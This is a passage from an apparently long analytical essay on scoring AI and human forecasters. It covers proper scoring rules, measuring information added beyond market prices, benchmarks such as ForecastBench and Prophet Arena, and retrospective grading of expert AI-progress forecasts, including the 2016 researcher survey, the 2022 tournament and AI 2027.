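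The ten kinds of event gave 60 pairs of models to compare. In more than 80% of the pairs, at least one of the two gaps was no larger than about 0.05, so one model was never much worse than the other for any user. Essentially all the pairs met a tolerance of 0.1. Strict agreement among all users was rare. These figures are estimates, and because each gap is a maximum over thresholds, chance differences tend to inflate it. Halving the error in an estimate takes about four times as many questions.

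### Taking forecasts at face value

The informativeness gap assumes that users believe the probabilities they are given, so it measures how useful forecasts are to people who trust them. This can differ greatly from how much information the forecasts carry.

Forecasters A and C from earlier are an example. A always stated the base rate of 40%, and C stated 100% and 0% but should have stated 60% and 20%. With the forecasts as stated, A has a gap of 0.4 over C, and C has a gap of 0.2 over A. If we correct C's probabilities, A's gap over C falls to zero and C's gap over A stays at 0.2. The ranking reverses, although C's forecasts contain the same information as before.

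Miscalibration probably explains much of the difference between the language models too. On the rain question, their probabilities were off by more than 35 percentage points on average. Feng and Tang found that the stated probability and the actual frequency fell on the same side of the 65% threshold for 82% of Gemini's forecasts but only 60% of Qwen's. A user who had corrected both models' probabilities using past records might have found a much smaller difference, or one in the opposite direction.

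The assumption is realistic for someone who sees one forecast from an unfamiliar system and has no track record to correct it with, but less realistic for a company that consults the same system every day.

Recalibrating forecasts can also make them less useful to some people. Feng and Tang applied six standard recalibration methods to the models' forecasts, fitting each on 45% of the data and testing it on the rest. They then measured how much better some user could do with the original forecasts than with the recalibrated ones. The difference was above 0.05 in nearly half of the cases for temperature scaling, which moves every probability toward or away from 50% by a common factor on the log-odds scale. It was above 0.05 in roughly 30% of cases for histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the past frequency in its bin. Temperature scaling never moves a forecast across 50%,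 so it can't affect a user who acts at that threshold, but it may mislead users with other thresholds even when it improves average calibration.

### Rules that reward gathering evidence

So far the forecasters' information has been fixed, but a rule's weights also affect how much information a forecaster chooses to collect. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, analyzes this effect for the expert mentioned earlier, who must forecast a biased coin and can pay for practice flips.

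Before any flips, every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n flips and k heads, the expert's probability of heads on the next flip is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Each flip costs c. To compare rules fairly, Neyman scales them so that an expert who knows the bias exactly has an expected score exactly 1 higher than an expert who knows nothing. Otherwise, any rule could induce more effort if its scores were multiplied by a large enough number.

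One more flip moves the forecast by an amount proportional to 1/n, and how much this improves the expected score depends on how sharply the rule's dome bends there. If the forecast is near q, the expected improvement is about

q(1 − q) w(q) / (2n²)

The expert stops when this falls below c, which happens after about

n = √(q(1 − q) w(q) / (2c))

flips. So a rule buys the most evidence about the probabilities near which it puts the most weight.

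After scaling, the Brier score has a weight of 24 everywhere, and the log score has a weight of about 5.2/(q(1 − q)). Suppose each flip takes a millionth of a unit off the expert's score. With the Brier score, the expert flips a fair coin about 1,700 times but a coin with a 5% chance of heads only about 750 times. With the log score, the expert flips either coin about 1,600 times, because the factor q(1 − q) cancels.

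Neyman summarizes each rule with an "incentivization index", for which lower is better:

∫ [x(1 − x) / w(x)]^(m/4) dx

Here x runs over all possible biases, and m is the power to which we raise the expert's errors before averaging them. When each flip costs little enough, the rule with the lower index leads to the smaller average error. For squared error (m = 2), the log score has the lower index, and its expected squared error is about 9% lower than the Brier score's. Under either rule, halving the typical error requires cutting the cost of a flip to one-sixteenth.

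No single rule is best for every m. For m = 1 or 2, a rule whose loss is the square root of the odds the forecaster gave against what happened is very close to optimal. It penalizes confident mistakes even more harshly than the log score does. The log score is nearly optimal for m = 4, and the Brier score for m = 16. When m is high, the largest errors count most, and they tend to occur with coins near 50%, which are the hardest to estimate. The Brier score does well there because it encourages more flips of those coins.

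The theorem strictly applies only as the cost of a flip approaches zero, although Neyman's simulations suggest that it also works at realistic costs. The more important assumption is that each flip provides independent evidence and costs the same. This is roughly true for weather forecasters, who run a simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions and count how often it rains. It fits research on AI progress less well, because ten reports about a new model may all rely on the same benchmark result, and reading the tenth may add almost nothing.

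## Measuring what a forecaster adds to public knowledge

An AI system that copied market prices would outrank most ForecastBench entrants while adding nothing to public knowledge. To measure what a forecaster adds, we have to remove what the price already accounts for. Subtracting the market's score from each forecaster's score doesn't do this, because it leaves the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions unchanged.

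### Subtracting the market's score

Suppose several forecasters all answer the same N questions. Let S_fi be the loss of forecaster f on question i, and M_i the loss of the market price on that question. The forecaster's average loss relative to the market is

(1/N) Σ (S_fi − M_i) = (average of S_fi) − (average of M_i)

The last term is the same for every forecaster, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Ranking forecasters by "score minus the market's score" therefore gives the same order as ranking them by score. This holds for any scoring rule and any reference, even the score of a random number generator. Subtracting the market's score does show which forecasters beat the market, but it can't move a copier below someone with original information and a worse score.

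*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) confirmed this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench questions from July 2024 to May 2026. In the first round, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069, better than all 130 AI entries (each a language model with a particular prompt). The best entry, GPT-4o with the price in its prompt, scored 0.100. Fourteen of the top 15 entries had seen the price. Ranking entries by "edge over the market" would have put these at the top.

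The cancellation fails if forecasters answer different questions. Suppose one forecaster has a Brier score of 0.06 on questions where the market scored 0.05, and another has 0.18 on questions where the market scored 0.20. The first has the better (lower) score, but only the second beat the market. Among 23 superforecasters who chose their own questions in the July 2024 round, the one who ranked 15th by Brier score had the largest lead over the market.

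Such reversals mostly reflect how hard each person's questions were. The standard remedy is to fit a model in which each loss is the sum of the question's difficulty, the forecaster's ability and noise. Subtracting the market's loss on a question from everyone's loss lowers that question's estimated difficulty by the same amount and leaves the estimated abilities unchanged. After this adjustment for difficulty, the two rankings of the superforecasters agreed again.

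ForecastBench's main leaderboard uses the market's Brier score as the measure of each market question's difficulty. This lets it compare current AI systems with superforecasters who answered entirely different questions in 2024. The adjustment would be exact if a forecaster's expected loss rose one-for-one with the market's. Dominus found that it rises only about two-thirds as fast, so forecasters tend to look better when their questions were hard by this measure. This made almost no difference for the superforecasters, whose questions were a mix of easy and hard.

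### Peer scores

Metaculus compares forecasters with each other instead of with a market. Its peer score is 100 times the difference between the average log score of everyone else on the question and the forecaster's own. Unlike the other scores here, higher is better. If n people forecast a question, a little algebra gives

peer score = 100 × n/(n − 1) × (group's average log score − forecaster's log score)

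where the average now includes the forecaster. If the same people answer every question and keep a forecast standing for the same length of time, the group's average is again the same for all of them. The peer score then ranks them exactly as the log score does.

On the live site, people skip questions and join late. Metaculus gives forecasters a score of zero for any question, or part of a question's lifetime, on which they have no forecast. This is the same as assuming they would have matched the others' average. The factor n/(n − 1) also gives more weight to questions with few forecasters, since it is 2 when two people answer and 1.02 when fifty do. So two people who both answer everything can be in a different order in the two rankings if the number of other forecasters varies.

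Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by the sum of their peer scores, which favors those who answer more questions. In its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, a bot called futuresearch had an average peer score good enough for the top five, but came 41st because it answered only 51 of the 297 questions. Metaculus explains that a high average over so few questions may be luck.

A positive peer score isn't evidence of contribution either. Metaculus points out that the score in effect compares a forecaster with the geometric mean of the other forecasts. The site's published median is usually better than that mean, so someone who copied it would usually get a positive score. Many tournament questions therefore hide the median for a period after they open.

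### Putting the price and the forecast in one regression

What we want to know is whether someone who has the price would predict better with the forecast as well. Suppose a market prices 45 questions about AI at 80% and another 45 at 20%, and both prices are calibrated. An outsider who hasn't seen the prices says 67% or 33%, and is also calibrated. The outcomes look like this:

| Market price | Outsider's forecast | Questions | Resolved yes |
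| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 67% | 27 | 24 (89%) |
| 80% | 33% | 18 | 12 (67%) |
| 20% | 67% | 18 | 6 (33%) |
| 20% | 33% | 27 | 3 (11%) |

The outsider's Brier score is 0.222, which is worse than the market's 0.160. But the outsider's forecasts add information that the price alone doesn't provide, because they split the questions priced at 80% into a group where the correct probability is 89% and another where it is 67%.

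A logistic regression extracts this information. Write L(p) for the log-odds of a probability, ln(p/(1 − p)). We model the chance of yes as

L(chance of yes) = a + b · L(price) + c · L(forecast)

and choose a, b and c to give the best log score on the questions. In this example, a is 0, and b and c are both 1. A price of 80% is odds of 4 to 1 and a forecast of 67% is odds of 2 to 1, so together they give 8 to 1, or 89%.

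Economists call this a forecast-encompassing regression. If c is zero, the price "encompasses" the forecast, meaning the forecast adds nothing to it. Ranking forecasters by c is unreliable when they stay close to the price. If a forecaster copies the price exactly, the two log-odds are equal, so any split of the same total between b and c fits equally well. Vaticinus Research estimated c for each AI entry on random halves of the questions and compared the resulting rankings. Their correlation averaged 0.22 over the 25 rounds, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score.

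The improvement in fit doesn't have this problem:

gain = average log score using the price alone − average log score using the price and the forecast

Both log scores come from fitted regressions. Statisticians call the difference between them a log-likelihood gain, because a model's log-likelihood is minus its total log score. The copier's gain is exactly zero, however we split the weight between b and c. The outsider's gain is 0.500 − 0.464 = 0.036 nats per question. With enough data and the right form of regression, the gain is the mutual information between forecast and outcome given the price. The price-only regression has its own a and b, so a forecaster gets no credit for noticing that prices are generally too extreme or too close to 50%.

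### Luck, overconfidence and chosen questions

Adding a forecast can't worsen the regression's fit to the data it was estimated on, so even random numbers will appear to contribute something. If a forecast is useless, then in large samples 2N times its gain, where N is the number of questions, follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. That distribution has a mean of 1, so the average spurious gain is 1/(2N). This is 0.002 nats for 250 questions and 0.0125 for 40. For the outsider's 90 questions it is 0.006, and subtracting that leaves a corrected gain of 0.031.

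Subtracting 1/(2N) removes the average effect of luck but not the luck in a particular record. By the usual calculation for such tests, we would need about 110 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.036 nats at the 5% significance level, and nearly 4,000 for a gain of 0.001 nats. Rankings of individual AI entries by their gain were even less stable than rankings by c, with a correlation of 0.09 between halves. Vaticinus Research therefore uses the gain only for large groups of forecasters.

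Like resolution, the gain does not penalize overconfidence. If the outsider had said 99% and 1% instead of 67% and 33%, the fitted value of c would have been 0.15 instead of 1, and the combined probabilities would have been the same. The gain would still be 0.036, although the outsider's Brier score would have risen to 0.327. The informativeness gap would penalize the overconfidence because it uses the stated probabilities without recalibrating them.

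A third problem arises if forecasters can choose their questions. Suppose an analyst knows something the market doesn't about one question in ten. The analyst's average gain per question will be only a tenth as large if they answer every question as it would be if they answered just those. The analyst's knowledge is the same either way, so comparing gains makes sense only when everyone answers the same set of questions. The time of the reference price must also be fixed, or a forecaster could wait for news and be compared with a price from before it broke.

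### Betting against the price

Another test of contribution is whether a forecaster could make money betting at market prices. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) presents Prophet Arena, a benchmark that reports market return separately from Brier score and calibration. The benchmark bets an imaginary dollar in every market, buying "yes" if the AI's forecast is above the price and "no" if it is below. A dollar spent on "yes" at a price of 80 cents returns $1.25 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't.

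If prices are fair and trading is free, anyone without extra information should get back an average of $1.00. But a forecaster with extra information can also fail to profit under this rule:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Gain (nats) | Return per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copier | 0.160 | 0 | $1.00 |
| Outsider, says 67% or 33% | 0.222 | 0.036 | $1.00 |
| Overconfident outsider, says 99% or 1% | 0.327 | 0.036 | $1.33 |

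When the price is 80%, the outsider's forecast is always lower, so under this rule the outsider always buys "no", even on the questions where the right probability is 89%. The outsider wastes the information by betting on the forecast alone instead of combining it with the price. The overconfident outsider's forecasts are extreme enough to fall on the correct side of the price every time. So the return measures something other than closeness, but it depends on how bold a forecaster is as well as on what they know.

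Yang and colleagues tested 23 language models on 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025, about three-quarters of them in sports. Every model received the same news articles and the current prices. These are some of the results:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Return per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.94 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.91 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.90 |

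GPT-5's forecasts were slightly closer to the outcomes than the market's, but it still lost 6 cents on the dollar. Grok-4 had a better Brier score than Claude Sonnet 4 but lost more money. A forecast that matches the market price favors neither side, and the rule resolves ties in favor of "yes", so the market's own return seems to be the return from buying "yes" in every market. If so, "yes" contracts were overpriced on average, and some of the differences between models may come from how often each bought them.

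Anecdotes from real trading are encouraging. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, from September 2026, reports that the startup FutureSearch had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with prices on the prediction market Kalshi. A developer of another AI forecaster, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical user of AI forecasts would earn.

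### An AI system that adds to the market

The strongest evidence that an AI system can contribute comes from the AIA Forecaster. Its makers, Alur and colleagues, work at the investment firm Bridgewater, which has an obvious interest in forecasts that improve on market prices. Their method was simpler than the logistic regression. They blended the two forecasts directly,

blend = w · forecast + (1 − w) · price

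and chose the weight w, between 0 and 1, that gave the best Brier score. To avoid testing the weight on the data that set it, they left out one question at a time and predicted it with a weight fitted to the others.

On the questions from heavily traded markets described earlier, where the blend beat the price by about 0.005, the system's weight was 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.47. The 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets, with five forecast dates each, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,610 questions from separate markets would.

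They also tried the blend on 76 ForecastBench market questions. There the system got a weight of 0.87, and blending in the price made its score slightly worse (0.079 instead of 0.075). The system appears to have already had the price in its prompt for this test, since its score without the price was 0.085, so the result doesn't mean that the price was useless. The better comparison is between the price alone, at 0.097, and the system that combined the price with its own research, at 0.075.

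Both tests were retrospective, so a search engine could return an article written after the event. The AI would then learn something that traders couldn't have known, and its forecast would look like original insight. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of search results leaked later information. Assuming the worst about every suspicious ForecastBench question raised the system's Brier score there by less than 0.001. They also ran the system on open markets, where such leaks are impossible. On the 64 that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111, but that is too few markets to tell which forecasts better.

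### Twenty-five rounds of standard models

Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems and so has a commercial interest in the subject, found that AI contributed almost nothing. Its study covers 370,972 forecasts that ForecastBench's organizers collected by running then-leading language models with standard prompts. Some prompts included the market price or news articles. The models range from GPT-3.5 to versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The only human forecasts are from July 2024.

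| Forecasters | Average gain (nats) | After subtracting 1/(2N) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard AI models, 25 rounds | 0.0046 | 0.0012 |
| Individual superforecasters, one round | 0.109 | 0.091 |
| Median of the superforecasters, one round | 0.126 | 0.117 |

The correction removes about three-quarters of the models' apparent gain. It also affects the trend, because recent rounds have fewer resolved questions and therefore more spurious gain. After the correction, newer models contributed no more than older ones, and the estimated trend was a slight decline of 0.004 nats a year.

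The study also compared 46 pairs of entries that differed only in whether the prompt included the market price. In all 17 underlying models, including the price moved the forecasts closer to it and improved the Brier score, typically by 0.033. The gain stayed close to zero, at 0.0008 nats without the price and 0.0028 with it, so the forecasts added almost no information to the market price in either case.

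The result for the models seems solid. Fitting the regression on half the questions of the July 2024 round and testing it on the other half gave a gain of −0.001 nats, also close to zero. The human figure is much less certain. The typical superforecaster answered about 28 market questions, and 1/(2N) is a large-sample correction that may be too small for a regression on so few questions. When Vaticinus Research compared superforecasters and models on the same 56 questions, the superforecasters' contribution was 0.087 nats higher, but the 95% interval is 0.004 to 0.177.

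Some of the superforecasters' contribution may also have been public knowledge. ForecastBench's prompts show the price from ten days before forecasts are due, and Vaticinus Research appears to use this price as its reference. On the 56 questions, that price scored 0.131 and the superforecasters' median scored 0.087, a lead of 0.044. Dominus gives 0.100 for the price on the due date and 0.083 for the superforecasters, a lead of 0.017, on what must be nearly the same questions. So more than half of the superforecasters' lead over the older price could come from ten days of news, which anyone could have picked up by checking the current price.

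### Why both results can hold

The two studies measure contribution in different units, but their results still differ after conversion to the same unit. If the AIA blend is calibrated, its improvement of 0.005 in Brier score corresponds to at least about 0.01 nats, roughly ten times the average for the standard models.

A more likely explanation is that the studies tested different kinds of forecaster. ForecastBench's standard models answer from their training and the prompt. The AIA Forecaster makes ten separate forecasts, each with its own news searches, and another AI agent then searches again to resolve disagreements among them. On the 64 live markets, switching off search raised its Brier score from 0.100 to 0.361, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. Without recent news, even a model that reasons well is unlikely to provide information that traders don't already have.

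Vaticinus Research found a hint of the same pattern. Systems entered by outside teams, many of which do their own research, had an average gain of 0.004 nats, about three times that of the standard models. But without the best of their 13 rounds, the average fell to about zero. A better test of this explanation would be to run the AIA Forecaster on ForecastBench's market questions and compute its gain over an up-to-date price.

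Dominus analyzed ForecastBench separately and reached a compatible conclusion about the standard models, but measured closeness instead of the gain. When the models weren't given the price, their typical score on market questions was equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.24, barely better than always saying 50%. When they were given it, the score was about 0.10, still worse than the 0.085 they would have got by repeating the price. This is only a partial replication because it uses the same benchmark and its human forecasts come from the same single round.

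### What a tie leaves unknown

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 standings, Cassi AI's system ranked first, but its difference from the superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first from a named team to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. In September, AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to humans and AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, puts general-purpose models only about six months behind the specialized systems.

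The closest recent comparison on shared questions is Metaculus's FutureEval series, in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best bots. Each team's forecast is usually the median of its members' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935), down from 1.25 points in the spring and 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the summer's individual rankings, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. As Metaculus noted after the spring round, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the teams are equal.

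Two forecasters can both tie the market's score and still add different amounts of information to its price. Suppose both say 80% or 20%, like the market in the earlier example, and have the same Brier score of 0.16. One copies the price, and the other has equally good evidence that is independent of the market's. Adding the copier's forecasts to the regression leaves the score at 0.16, while adding the other forecaster's lowers it to 0.118 and contributes 0.126 nats of information.

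What separates these two cases is how much the tied forecasters disagree. For any two forecasts p and q and an outcome y,

((p + q)/2 − y)² = ½(p − y)² + ½(q − y)² − ¼(p − q)²

Averaging two forecasts gives a Brier score better than the average of their scores by a quarter of their mean squared difference. If two forecasters have equal scores but their forecasts differ at all, the average beats both. If the forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, the improvement is 0.01. Part of this improvement may come from canceling noise rather than pooling evidence, but someone who already has one of the forecasts still benefits from the other.

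In FutureEval's spring round, the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, so they couldn't have come close to the professionals' scores by copying them. The professionals did better on 64% of that round's questions, but the bots' wins tended to be larger, so the two teams clearly disagreed. Averaging forecasts also helps under the log score. If head-to-head points are on the same scale as peer scores, the professionals' summer lead was 0.0026 nats. With a lead of that size, an equal mix of the two teams' forecasts would have beaten both teams on questions near 50% if their forecasts typically differed by more than about five percentage points.

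ForecastBench can't yet measure what superforecasters and Cassi's system add to each other's forecasts, because they answered different questions, which leaves no pairs of forecasts to average. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in fall 2026. If current AI systems answer the same questions, researchers will be able to make this measurement for them.

Critics suspect that some AI systems have caught up with human forecasters by following markets. In July 2026, the Financial Times compared an AI system with superforecasters and market prices on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, and the AI matched the market. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI that relies on market trackers will change its forecast whenever the market moves, whereas the superforecasters kept their forecasts steady when prices swung and were right. Good Judgment sells superforecasters'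 services, and a few rate decisions are very little evidence.

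## What scoring has shown about experts who forecast AI

Most forecasts of AI progress have no market price to compare them with, and many won't resolve for years. Four sets of forecasts are now old enough to grade at least in part: a 2016 survey of researchers, a 2022 tournament, a survey about the year 2025, and a scenario called *AI 2027*. Their graders used different methods, but mostly measured how close the forecasts came to what happened.

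### Researchers in 2016

In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks. For each task, respondents gave the number of years until it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the survey, noted that the nearer milestones would eventually provide evidence about how reliable individual experts were.

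Levermore (2023) graded 32 of these milestones 6.5 years later, but used the forecasts for 5.5 years to allow for the labs' extra year. Levermore judged that AI had reached ten, such as transcribing speech as well as people do, but not the other 22, such as folding laundry. Levermore used the median answer for each milestone and rounded it down to the nearest stated probability. For example, if the researchers gave a task a 10% chance by year 3 and a 50% chance by year 7, the forecast for 5.5 years counted as 10%.

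The resulting Brier score was 0.21. When Levermore made every date 1.5 times later, the score was 0.26 or 0.27 (the post gives both figures), and with every date 1.5 times sooner it was 0.29. Levermore concluded that the researchers had done fairly well, but these comparisons are sensitive to the rounding. If no forecast can go below 10%, as Levermore describes the method, the published medians give 0.24 for the later dates and 0.25 for the sooner ones.

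We also can't tell from the altered forecasts whether the researchers did better than someone who knew much less. A forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance, the share of tasks AI actually achieved, would have scored 0.215, while the researchers scored 0.213.

Repeating 31% for every task benefits from hindsight, since nobody in 2016 knew that would be the share. But the result hardly depends on it. If we draw straight lines between the researchers' stated years instead of rounding down, their forecasts imply that AI would reach about nine of the 32 milestones, an average chance of 29%. Someone who knew only that average and gave it to every task would have scored 0.216, the same as the researchers' interpolated forecasts.

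Murphy's split shows how much information the rounded forecasts carried:

| Forecast | Milestones | Reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| 50% | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| 90% | 1 | 1 (100%) |

Miscalibration is 0.018 and resolution is 0.021. AI reached more of the milestones that the researchers thought more likely, but about 70% of the resolution comes from one task, winning the World Series of Poker. If we shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the resolution would still average 0.014, and about one shuffle in nine would score at least as well as the researchers did. So the record is weak evidence that the researchers had some knowledge of which tasks would come first.

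The grading also involved judgment. Levermore's 90% interval for the number of milestones reached was 7 to 15. The survey's wording affected the forecasts. Respondents asked when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to write a top-forty song gave a median answer of ten years, but those asked for the chance that it could do so within ten years gave a median of 27.5%. Grading the forecasts again would be more informative, because by 2026 the median date for a 50% chance had passed for 28 of the 32 milestones.

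### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports these probabilities for what AI systems went on to achieve:

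| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If we treat each row as one forecast, the superforecasters' average log score is 2.60 nats and the experts' is 1.55. The product of the probabilities assigned to the four outcomes is 65 times as high for the experts as for the superforecasters. That would be strong evidence if the questions were independent, but rapid progress in language models could explain all four results. If together they count as only one typical question, the ratio is about 3 to 1.

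An earlier contest showed a similar pattern. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Steinhardt's forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' were still too low. The contest isn't fully independent evidence, because MATH was also one of its benchmarks.

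Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public was much less accurate, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The climate questions suggest one reason why the experts' lead on AI didn't carry over. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by more than superforecasters did. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.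 Some of their advantage on AI may therefore reflect a general tendency to expect a lot of progress in one's own field rather than better information about which advances would come.

Individual participants in this tournament failed to beat either of two simple formulas, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individuals were. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but no evidence that it beat the trend formula.

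These results cover every subject in the tournament. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of "no change" would have done badly on the AI benchmarks. The comparison also measures only how close forecasts came to the outcomes. A forecaster can score worse than a reference forecast and still improve it when the two are combined, as in the earlier example of the outsider and the market price.

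### The AI 2025 survey

Around the start of 2025, the publication AI Digest asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI analyzed the answers of 421 people. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half of the 421 expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the group was unusually optimistic about AI's capabilities.

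For seven quantities, respondents gave a median and could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. In the table, the starting values for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include results for OpenAI's o3 model, which came out while the survey was open.

| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
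| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 25% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
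| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were very close to the actual results. Revenue was nearly double the median forecast, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date.

Ideally, 80% of the ranges would contain the outcome. Over the seven questions, 702 of 906 did, or 77%. That looks much better than the record of Cooke's panels, whose members tended to give ranges that were too narrow. But the 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes, and everyone who forecast revenue was tested on the same number. One surprise can make a whole crowd look overconfident, and an uneventful year can make it look well calibrated. Fewer than two in five respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones. (Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld outcome from 66% to 73% after publishing,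 so the percentage for that row may refer to the lower figure.)

The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework.

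The survey also has a leaderboard of individuals, with scores from about −6 to 2, where higher is better. Epoch AI's analysis doesn't give the scoring formula, so a reader can't tell whether honest forecasts were the best way to reach the top. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that helped analyze the survey, chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason.

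The ranking also depended on when people answered. Of the 413 forecasters on the leaderboard, 138 answered before OpenAI announced o3 and 275 afterward. The announcement raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low before the news and about 10% too high after it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, came 41st overall but eighth among those who answered before the announcement.

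Forecasters who expected AI to outperform human workers at everything by 2030, the group's median date, had almost the same average accuracy score on benchmark forecasts as those who expected it later (p = 0.39). The group's record on benchmarks therefore doesn't favor either view, though the project notes that a naive reading would put AI on track for 2030 because the benchmark forecasts were about right. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark results and disagree about how much those results matter.

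### Grading a scenario by its pace

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario included numbers that the project could later check. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

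For each prediction, they calculated a multiplier. A value of 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

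The overall figure depends on how these multipliers are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the project averaged within each category before combining the categories, and got 58% to 66%. Treating each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. There was also some doubt about what the scenario had predicted for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on its published graph, which contained an error.

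*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%, with 75% as a working figure. This doesn't show that AI had sped up since February, because the project had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been well behind schedule.

A pace multiplier is useful for adjusting a timeline, which is what the project uses it for, but it isn't a proper score. If one multiplier is 0.5 and another is 1.5, they average to a perfect 1, although both predictions were wrong. Penalizing the distance from 1 doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a forecaster thinks a benchmark score will rise by either 10 points or 30, with equal probability. If they predict a rise of g points, somewhere between 10 and 30, the expected penalty is

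½(1 − 10/g) + ½(30/g − 1) = 10/g

which falls as g rises. The best prediction is therefore 30, the fastest progress the forecaster thinks possible. Squaring the distance gives a best prediction of 25, still above the mean of 20. Dividing by the prediction makes errors look smaller when the prediction is large.

A scenario has to attach probabilities to its numbers to be scored properly. *AI 2027* made a point forecast of 85% for SWE-bench Verified, so its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is 10.5 points. If it had given equal chances to 85% and 75%, the CRPS would have been 3.0. *AI 2027* would also need to specify in advance the date and source for each number, how to combine the scores, and which predictions to count.

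Stating probabilities would also separate the story from its authors' beliefs. In the scenario, AI became a superhuman coder in March 2027, but Lifland, one of the authors, had a median date of 2030 for that milestone. Slower progress than in the story therefore wasn't necessarily a surprise to Lifland, and we can't use the multiplier to judge Lifland's own forecasts.

### Few questions, closely related

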